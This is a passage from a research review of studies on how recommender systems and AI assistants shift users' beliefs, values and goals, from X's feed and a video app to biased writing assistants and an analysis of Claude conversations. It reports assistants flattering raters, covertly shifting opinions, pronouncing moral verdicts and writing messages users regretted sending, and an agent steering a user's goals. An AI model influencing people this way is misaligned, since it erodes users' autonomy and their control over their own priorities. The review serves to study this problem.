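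These problems affect assistants as well as recommenders. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of chat assistants, in which people rate answers after reading them, to judging an interaction by the preferences the person has at the end. Such training can reward a system for winning over its raters, for instance by flattering them. They say the flattery already seen in chat assistants is consistent with this, which is a weaker claim than that the training caused it.

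The same numbers that apply to Bob could also apply to Ines, who dislikes the first jazz track, comes to love jazz, and enjoys every track afterwards. Yet most people would object to what the AI did to Bob and be pleased for Ines. Carroll and colleagues likewise show that changing the story behind one of their examples can reverse people's intuitions about it, so the formal structure alone may not show which objective is right. A method that detected every case of preference drift would therefore still not show which cases to prevent. That depends on which self has authority over the others, which is tied to the question of whether a changed goal is still the user's own.

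Carroll and colleagues see some reason for hope. People have not solved this problem, yet they help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable. AI systems might manage something similar.

### Work since 2024

Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should mainly concern how the systems influence the way people's preferences develop. In their view, good development is coherent, well informed and free of manipulation. The person endorses it on reflection, and it leaves them more capable when the future is uncertain. These criteria give researchers more to look for than how far preferences have moved from a baseline. But each criterion needs its own measurement, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that measuring a preference can change it.

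*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) is a theoretical analysis of a recommender that wrongly assumes its users' tastes are fixed. The system learns from feedback after every recommendation, while users' preferences move towards what it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns their preferences correctly. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a system has left its users' tastes unchanged, since those tastes may have shifted to match the predictions. The analysis also suggests that systems that stick to what has worked and seldom try anything new can polarise their users.

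In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) share the concern that tests of single chatbot conversations miss slow influence. They call for records of the same people's conversations over long periods, together with repeated questionnaires on values and well-being. Randomised trials that follow people over time are the best way to establish what caused a change, but the ones they cite lasted three to twelve weeks, and Nadia's agent proposed the half marathon a year after her first request. Longer trials lose more participants, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not use a chatbot as they normally would.

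## What field and laboratory studies of recommender systems found

Few studies of real recommender systems can distinguish preference drift from other reasons someone like Ines might play more jazz. Most recorded what people watched, played or bought. Fewer also surveyed people about their beliefs or political attitudes. Of these measures, attitudes are the closest to the priorities that guide a person's goals.

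### Political attitudes

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, while the algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X had no part in the study.

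About three-quarters of these people had already been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, in which the researchers turned the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and off for people who had been using the algorithmic one.

| After seven weeks | Used to chronological: stayed | Used to chronological: switched to algorithmic | Used to algorithmic: stayed | Used to algorithmic: switched to chronological |
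|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Give priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

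Turning the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions, and each difference between the first two columns is larger than chance would usually produce. Turning it off made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes. On a scale combining all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on shifted people by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and turning it off by 0.02. The 0.12 shift is small, but it happened in only seven weeks. Neither change affected which party people identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other party, or their well-being.

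The change in priorities is most relevant to agency transfer, because deciding which problems matter most is close to ranking one's goals. But these were priorities for the country, and a person can change her mind about inflation without changing what she wants from her own life.

The accounts people followed help explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those who turned the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so its earlier suggestions still affected what they saw.

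If this is right, the lasting change may have been more to people's lists of accounts than to the people themselves. In the terms used for Ines, the options shown had changed, and they stayed changed after the algorithm that first supplied them was gone. Someone who cleared the list might drift back to her old opinions, but the experiment can't show whether she would, because nobody's list was cleared.

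The study also can't show directly that the effect lasts, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups of people who had chosen different feeds. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and people who do so may care more about control and react differently to what they see. The result held after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers accept that personality differences could explain part of the asymmetry.

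The people whose views shifted also seem to have been those who already leaned that way. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect and Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. An algorithm that strengthens existing leanings is less worrying than one that converts people, but when a person's leanings conflict, it could still change which leaning is stronger.

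The asymmetry makes an earlier result less reassuring. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that these users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change during the study. Because the experiment only tested removing the algorithm, years of using it may already have changed their attitudes.

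Other experiments that Gauthier and colleagues review fit this reading. People who stopped using Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, perhaps because leaving also cut them off from the accounts they followed. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. A recent experiment on X used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, whereas seven weeks of X's ordinary algorithm did not. A feed can evidently change these feelings, but how much depends on what it is built to favour.

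The evidence of influence is mixed. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations found little sign of filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their existing views. The effects found on X come from one platform in one summer, and they depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

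### What people did after a one-week campaign

A recommender system also learns from its users, so an effect can last because the system has changed, even if the person has not. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed an attempt by a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users to get people to go to bed.

For a week in spring 2022, the app promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, the system added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 users who got no bonus.

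The campaign backfired. Users in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Only 18% of the campaign group had received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips alone caused the increase at night, they must have raised night-time use by about 93% among people who received one because of the bonus. That is a lot for a single video in a feed that typically contains 400 a day, and Luo and colleagues themselves describe the effects as unusually large.

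Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher than the control group's for six weeks after the campaign, then became indistinguishable from it. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content to detect that they liked it. The clips gave it new data, and it adjusted their feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of videos about games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. Categories generally gained more if fans of celebrity videos had also tended to watch them before the campaign. Live broadcasts, which the video recommender doesn't select, gained nothing. This is evidence against the idea that the clips simply made people like the app more.

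The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence fits it poorly. Celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the clips, rose by only 0.6%, far less than games. It would probably have gained more if the system had learned that these users liked celebrities. Luo and colleagues also point out that the effect was largest among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but those differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Users also became more likely to watch what the system showed them in almost every category, which could result from better matching or from a change in the users.

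If the explanation is right, the app found tastes that users already had and served them better, without necessarily changing them. Its logs would look much the same if users' preferences had drifted.

The app might still have affected people's goals. A user who wanted to sleep more and also enjoyed videos about games could have kept both wishes while the app got better at satisfying the second. The system could learn what she watched at two in the morning, but she had no obvious way to tell it she would rather have been asleep. The experiment did not measure whether users wanted to sleep earlier or how they felt about staying up.

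### What people chose to hear and watch

An earlier experiment on consumption, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), compared two ways of choosing which podcasts to recommend to Spotify users. It covered about 900,000 users in seventeen countries, according to a fuller version of the paper. One group received recommendations based on the music each person had played, and the other received the podcasts most popular among demographically similar people.

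People with personalised recommendations streamed more podcasts, but each person's podcasts were less varied. Across all users, however, listening became more varied. If everyone gets the same popular podcasts, each person may hear a mixture of subjects, but the whole group hears the same mixture. With personalisation, Ines might get five podcasts about jazz while her neighbour gets five about football.

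Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of personalising them, not the effect of recommendations themselves. People would probably listen to a narrower range of podcasts whenever the app showed them a narrower range, so the result doesn't show that their interests had narrowed.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to separate the effect of seeing an option from the effect of learning something about it. They ran it on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that predicts how a user will rate films. The site doesn't show or sell films, so its operators gain nothing by promoting one over another.

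For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predictions. They then randomly put one film from each three into each of these sets:

- a control set, which the study neither recommended nor asked about;
- an exposure set, which appeared only in surveys asking how much the user expected to like each film;
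- a recommendation set, which appeared in the surveys and could also appear among the site's "top picks" for that user.

The survey made people think of a film without recommending it, so any extra viewing of the recommended films could come from the recommendation itself. The main analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months in 2021. The site doesn't observe what people watch, so the researchers used two measures of viewing. The broad measure counted any film a user rated, and the stricter one also relied on survey answers about when the user had watched it. The table uses the groups of three films in which at least one appeared in a survey or a recommendation.

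| Films | Watched, broad measure | Watched, strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.6% | 3.2% |

On the strict measure, simply bringing a film to someone's attention made little difference, while recommending it more than doubled the chance that they watched it. On the broad measure, the two effects were about equal. On both measures, the site influenced people through more than its choice of which films to show them, although they still didn't watch most of the films it recommended.

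### What people expected to like

Aridor and colleagues also used the same surveys to check whether recommendations changed people's beliefs. Users predicted how they would rate each unwatched film and said how sure they were. The researchers compared answers from before and after a recommendation with answers about similar films that the site had not recommended.

On average, recommendations did not make people detectably more certain about the film or bring their expected rating detectably closer to the site's prediction. But among people who were least certain beforehand, a recommendation brought the expected rating closer to the site's prediction by about a twentieth of a star on a five-star scale.

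That estimate may be too low, because the second survey covered only films that people still hadn't watched. People fully convinced by a recommendation would probably have watched the film and dropped out of the comparison. But the result is consistent with the Anthropic trial, where analysts without a settled view followed the agent most.

Recommendations also prompted people to look for more information. In the control set, people opened the page with a film's cast, trailer and synopsis for 1.2% of films. Recommending a film raised this share by 4.5 percentage points, while asking about it in a survey had no effect. This is some evidence that users don't just passively take what software offers, although the page they opened was on the same site that made the recommendation.

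Changes in expected ratings are changes in belief, so these results could have occurred without any change in what people wanted. People's expectations were also accurate on average, judging by their ratings after watching.

MovieLens is also an unusually favourable setting. The participants had agreed to take part and had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films, so they knew their own tastes and the site well. A commercial service that earns more from some films than from others might recommend differently.

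### How hard it was to change taste

The study with the longest record, *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), tried to measure preferences more directly. Rystrøm used about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018 to examine whether it had become harder for Amazon's customers to move away from a kind of book they used to like.

He calculated a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which other researchers had proposed for MovieLens. Suppose Ines used to read many thrillers and then lost interest. The calculation runs as follows:

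1. For each period, multiply her rating of each book by how closely the book fits the thriller category, and add up the results. This gives her apparent preference for thrillers in that period.
2. Take the average of her recent scores and draw a band around it, two standard deviations above and two below. The band represents what the system would expect of her.
3. Find a time when her score was above the band and a later time when it fell below. This counts as a change of preference.
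4. Add up her scores for the periods in between, when she was still inside the band.

A larger total means she generated more activity before her loss of interest became unmistakable. The idea is that if a system adapts quickly, she should be able to show a change with little effort.

After adjusting for how many books each person rated, Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years. The analysis included some 50,000 people, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

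The meaning of the trend is much less clear, because the measure exists only for people who changed their preferences. It leaves out anyone who kept reading thrillers for twenty years, though a coercive recommender would have constrained those people most. It also excludes people who rated few books, who made up nearly all of the roughly 15 million customers in the data.

The data do not record what Amazon recommended, or what people browsed or bought without rating it. Amazon's customers write ratings partly to help other shoppers, so a change in reviewing habits could affect the measure without any change in recommendations. The study had no similar bookshop without a recommender to compare with Amazon, whose customer base grew enormously over the period. Rystrøm says he did not find a "smoking gun" for manipulation. I would add that even a perfectly measured rise would show only that people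 took longer to leave a category, which could also happen because they liked it more.

Rystrøm also describes an earlier study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films users encountered became slightly less diverse over time. The decline was smaller among people who followed the site's recommendations than among those who didn't. People can evidently narrow their choices without a recommender, so narrowing alone is poor evidence that a recommender caused it.

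### What changed and how long it lasted

The evidence is strongest for behaviour and weakest for preferences. Some of the studies stopped collecting data when the intervention ended, so they cannot test whether changes lasted.

| What changed | Best evidence | Follow-up after the intervention ended | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Night use of a video app rose in a randomised trial of 200,000 people (Luo and colleagues) | Eight weeks, with a smaller effect still present at night | The system may have changed, and not its users |
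| Beliefs | Unsure people's expectations moved slightly towards the site's predictions (Aridor and colleagues) | None in this comparison, which used consecutive surveys while the study was running | The average effect was nil |
| Attitudes | Views on policy and current events moved after people switched to an algorithmic feed (Gauthier and colleagues) | None, since people were still on their assigned feeds at the final survey | Persistence is an inference from two different groups |
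| Preferences | A measure of the difficulty of leaving a category of books rose over twenty years (Rystrøm) | Not applicable, because there was no intervention | Many other things changed at Amazon |

None of these results establishes preference drift. The X experiment comes closest, because people's stated priorities changed and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the change to anything but the feed. Changes in behaviour alone are poor evidence of changed preferences, particularly because the laboratory study described earlier found that people adjust their choices to influence what a system will show them later.

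### Why a short experiment can miss slow change

Some effects take time to build up. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a trial on a platform for one-off jobs, where workers can save favourites. Within a month, a new recommendation method had clearly shifted attention towards job listings that were still active, but the share of those jobs that found a worker did not detectably rise.

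The researchers then simulated a longer trial. Recommendations settled into their new pattern after about 25 rounds, but the number of workers who had saved the listings and the number of jobs filled were still rising after 200. A round doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days, and a simulation can't prove that the jobs would have filled eventually, but it shows how a month-long trial could find no effect when the effect was only slow to appear. The trial concerned matching workers to jobs and gives no evidence about changed tastes, but saved listings work rather like followed accounts on X, since each one keeps affecting what a person sees.

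Other slow effects are too small to notice at first. In the X experiment, the margin of error on the combined scale of attitudes was roughly 0.085 standard deviations either way. Suppose a feed moved people by 0.01 a week. After seven weeks the total would be 0.07, and an experiment of that size would miss it more often than not. At the same pace it would reach 0.52 after a year, more than four times the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. (The pace would probably slow, as it did in the earlier model of small influences.)

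Running an experiment for longer helps, but it also gives the treatment group more time to influence the control group. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and point out that people in a control group are never fully isolated from those in the treatment group, whose choices influence them. The recommender can also spread this influence. On the video app, it learned from all users at once, so what it learned from the campaign group could have altered the control group's feeds and made the measured difference between the groups too small. Luo and colleagues note that only a tenth of users were in the campaign group, which limits the problem, but it would grow with a larger group or a longer trial.

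### From recommenders to agents

Pappalardo and colleagues treat AI assistants as a type of recommender, because both suggest items or provide solutions in response to a person's preferences or requests. Their survey covers social media, online shops, mapping services and generative AI. Grouping these systems together is reasonable for cataloguing research, but it can't show that they have the same effects. By 2024, the generative AI studies they classified had looked at the variety of generated content and at models that degrade over time. They list effects on individual users, such as narrower choices or more extreme views, only for social media, online shops and mapping services.

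People's beliefs moved most when they were unsure, both on MovieLens and in the Anthropic trial. Because the two systems were very different, this finding seems the most likely to apply to agents.

I also expect the consequences of accepted suggestions to outlast the suggestions, as they seem to have done on X. An X user has to decide to follow an account, but an agent that can write to a calendar or take out a subscription may need much less from its user to make a lasting change. If Nadia cancelled her agent, she would still have the race entry and the Sunday runs in her calendar.

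The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI agents. A recommender makes hundreds of suggestions a day that people can ignore by scrolling past. On MovieLens people watched 3% or 4% of the recommended films, whereas the analysts sided with their agent on 86% of judgment calls. These figures measure different things, since an analyst had to choose one of two options and nobody had to watch a film. Research on feeds can't show whether an agent that made one proposal a week, and usually had it accepted, would influence a person more than a feed she mostly ignores. It might influence her less if she thinks harder about each proposal.

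The MovieLens experiment was possible because a recommender ranks items from a catalogue. The researchers could list the films the site might have recommended and withhold a third of them that were just as good. An agent composes its proposals from what it knows about the user, so researchers have no list of equally good goals it might have suggested to Nadia instead of the half marathon. The Anthropic trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning the agent's lean, but each choice had only two options. For a question as open as how to spend a year of weekends, researchers would probably have to compare whole agents with different leans, which would take many more participants.

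Agents also interpret requests, which could help the user. On the video app, the viewer who wanted to sleep could only watch or not watch, but she could tell an agent that she wants to be in bed by midnight. The agent would then have both her stated aim and a record of what she does at two in the morning. Whether this protects her depends on which one it follows when they conflict. An agent that followed the record, as Nadia's did, would treat her much as the video app did.

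The systems also differ in purpose. X's algorithm favoured posts that drew many likes, reposts and comments, and the video app earns money from the time people spend on it. An agent's developer may reward it for finishing tasks or for answers that users rate highly, which would do less to encourage it to keep someone up at night. The agent could still favour goals that are easy to complete and report on, such as a race with a date and a training plan, over a slow Saturday.

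The clearest practical lesson from X is that tests of agents should start with people who have never used one. If researchers took agents away from established users and found their goals unchanged, the result would be ambiguous, as the null result on Facebook was. The agents might never have affected those goals, or they might have changed them in the first few months and the change lasted.

Only about a quarter of the X users in the study had avoided the algorithm, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. If agents become the default in the same way, non-users will become rarer and less typical, and experiments on them will reveal less about everyone else.

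## What studies of AI assistants found about users' values and choices

Studies of AI assistants test the third premise, that accepted choices have a lasting effect on what people want, more directly than studies of recommender systems do. Assistants interpret requests and give reasons, much as agents do. Some researchers have measured people's values or opinions after they used an assistant, while others have classified large numbers of real conversations or interviewed daily users at home.

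### Values after a short conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas from Reddit posts, each of which set the poster's own interests against ties to other people. One poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay put with a partner who liked where they lived. Another, aged 23, provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability but had signed a lease on a place two hours away.

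After advising on each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their own values. They worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the main considerations. The researchers told the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value.

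The questionnaire follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. People rate how closely short descriptions of a person match them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into one score for how much weight someone gives her own interests compared with her ties to others:

score = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

O is her average rating for openness to change, E for self-enhancement (such as achievement), C for conservation (such as security and tradition) and T for self-transcendence (such as concern for others). The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions in the first two groups. Because the score is a difference, someone who rates everything 5 gets the same score as someone who rates everything 3.

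Right after the second dilemma, the scores of people who had talked to an assistant had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than the control group's. All three assistants shifted scores in the same direction. The change came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and ratings for concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

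The shift faded quickly, though not quite as completely as it appears from those last figures, because roughly a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the control group's scores. All four groups gave more weight to personal interests at the end of the session than at the start, possibly because they had thought about such dilemmas three times.

It isn't clear why assistants that weren't told to favour personal interests still moved people towards them. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that the values AI models express resemble those of Western, educated and rich populations, which might explain the shift, but they did not test this. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time to think. How much people liked or trusted the assistant did not predict how far they moved.

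A shift that fades within minutes can still matter if the person makes a decision before it fades. Nadia could enter a race while her own ambitions briefly seem more important than her friends, and she would still have the entry and the training plan the next morning. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because participants were advising strangers and had no chance to commit to anything themselves.

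### A month of daily conversations

In a longer study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a person. The analysis covers 981 people.

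| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI: day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a person: day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Using ChatGPT every day did not by itself make people more willing to confide in it, since the group that kept to non-personal subjects barely changed. The group that discussed personal subjects became more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in people. The group free to discuss anything shifted in the same directions, but its shift away from confiding in people was not clearly different from the non-personal group's change. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so it compares only subjects of conversation and can't show how any of these groups would differ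 from people who used no AI.

Dropout also weakens the comparison. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, more than half left or failed to meet the study's requirements, such as a minimum number of daily conversations. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group were willing to choose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would not usually produce a gap that large in groups of about 330. People may have dropped out for different reasons in different groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but that may not remove every difference between the people who stayed in each group.

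People may have changed their beliefs about an option without changing what they wanted. Two laboratory experiments by the same team support this reading. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The same pattern appeared among people who had originally wanted a person. Talking to the AI also raised people's ratings of its emotional support by about a point on a seven-point scale. Someone who wants to feel understood, and finds that a chatbot helps with that more than she expected, still has the same goal but has another way to reach it.

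That change of means could still affect her goals later. Friends remind a person what she used to want, and in the earlier model of small influences such reminders help pull her back towards her original priorities. Nadia's friends can't object to her early nights if she only tells her agent how she feels about them. This is an inference, because the month-long study recorded whom people said they would choose, not whom they confided in. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it didn't measure whether the preference lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

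### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can also change people's opinions while helping to express them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their own answers to a survey afterwards.

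Most participants did not notice that the AI writing assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with it "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

The same group has since repeated the finding on other subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warning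 people beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift, although both methods had worked against misinformation in earlier research.

This can happen even when people reject ideas they disagree with. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with an opinionated assistant, accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never had to consider the ones it left out. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it describes what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, at the level of an individual writer.

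Just reading an AI summary may be enough to shift people's views. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but did not have a stronger effect on intentions or policy preferences.

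The researchers in the writing experiments chose the assistant's bias, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much users are influenced by products whose developers did not intend to promote a view. An opinion about the death penalty is also different from a goal for one's own life.

### How long the shifts last

Rahman and colleagues report that Teng and colleagues set up a chatbot to change people's moral judgments, and that a five-minute chat with it still affected those judgments two weeks later. Neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also describe a single 30-minute exercise, done without AI, that encouraged people to adopt particular values and still had detectable effects after four weeks.

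| What shifted | Exposure | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities among values (Rahman and colleagues) | One conversation of up to ten minutes | After the next task | No detectable difference from the control group |
| Opinions on public issues (Jakesch and colleagues, and the later experiments) | One piece of writing | Survey after the writing | Shifted |
| Moral judgments (Teng and colleagues) | One five-minute chat with a chatbot told to persuade | Two weeks later | Still shifted |
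| Choice of confidant (Shi and colleagues) | Daily chats for 28 days | Day 28 | Shifted, except after non-personal chats |

The longest-lasting shift came from deliberate persuasion about particular judgments, and the one that faded came from an open discussion that made some values more prominent. This may be because people can remember an argument and its conclusion, whereas a change of emphasis has to be continually renewed. A goal such as running a half marathon might last because it is a definite conclusion with reasons attached, but it also depends on how much weight Nadia gives to exercise compared with friends.

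An agent could also repeatedly renew the emphasis. If Rahman's participants had talked to an assistant before every decision, the fading might have mattered much less, because each conversation could have influenced them again. Or they might have got used to the assistant, and each conversation would have had less effect. Rahman and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

### Three kinds of distortion

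Laboratory experiments can't show how often assistants influence people in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs of such influence. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study is the source of the estimate, cited earlier in this report, that about one conversation in 6,000 nudged a user into a decision that conflicted with her values.

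Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that any of these is true:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit her values.

They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead lead her to put economic needs above the environment, though she doesn't really hold that view. Or her beliefs and values might be unaffected, but because she is short of time, she asks the assistant to write a public comment and sends one that misstates her position.

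The second of the three distortions is closest to agency transfer, since it concerns how a person ranks what matters to her. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person in many situations, not passing preferences. The definition doesn't count skill loss unless the skill helped the person to see the world accurately or live by her values. For example, it doesn't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Deferring to an adviser doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of the three distortions.

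A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about her own health. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but actually does so only by failing to act in the patient's interest. In conversations with AI, the potential for the second and third distortions exists when users hand moral judgments or value-laden decisions to the assistant.

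The researchers counted a distortion as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying that she regretted following the assistant's advice.

### How the classification worked

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy, in four steps:

1. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims.
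2. A larger Claude model rated each remaining conversation for the potential for each distortion, on a scale from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual distortion.
3. The larger model wrote a short description of what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

The scale depends on how much a user hands over and how regularly:

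| Rating | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps her clarify her own values | The assistant helps with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | She occasionally asks its opinion but keeps the authority | She asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | She regularly lets it decide what is right, for example whether she is a good person | She regularly hands over some significant decisions |
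| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgment to it | She hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Sharma and colleagues checked the model against human raters, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate would count as agreement, even though many of the published rates include moderate conversations and exclude mild ones. Claude was also judging Claude, so the classifier might have missed advice that seemed reasonable to both models. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, which is another reason the rates are probably somewhat too low.

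### What the conversations contained

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Severe potential was rare for all three distortions:

| Distortion | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These averages combine topics with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. The risk for somebody who uses an assistant mainly for personal advice is therefore much higher than the average.

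In conversations with potential for value distortion, Claude often passed judgment on other people. Users asked whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and Claude gave verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user thought acceptable in a relationship. When users delegated actions, Claude most often wrote complete messages for them to send, commonly in personal relationships. Some users seemed to send these word for word and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained signs of actual distortion of users' actions.

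The absence of detected cases of distorted value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. But if an assistant had changed what a user cares about, the user would probably judge its advice by the new values and approve of it. A user who acts on a false belief about a conspiracy may discover the error, but no outside fact can contradict a changed priority. The method would therefore tend to miss the cases that matter most for agency transfer. Sharma and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that distortion can happen without the user's awareness.

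Most users who handed over value judgments or actions kept doing so to a similar degree during the conversation, returning for instructions as each new decision came up. This is some evidence against rapid escalation. However, conversations that distorted users' beliefs mostly did escalate, as users sought confirmation and built on it. A model identified these patterns from summaries of groups of conversations, and the researchers found that the summaries did not always match the conversations accurately. The patterns also cover only what happened before the user closed the chat.

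### Why single transcripts cannot show change over months

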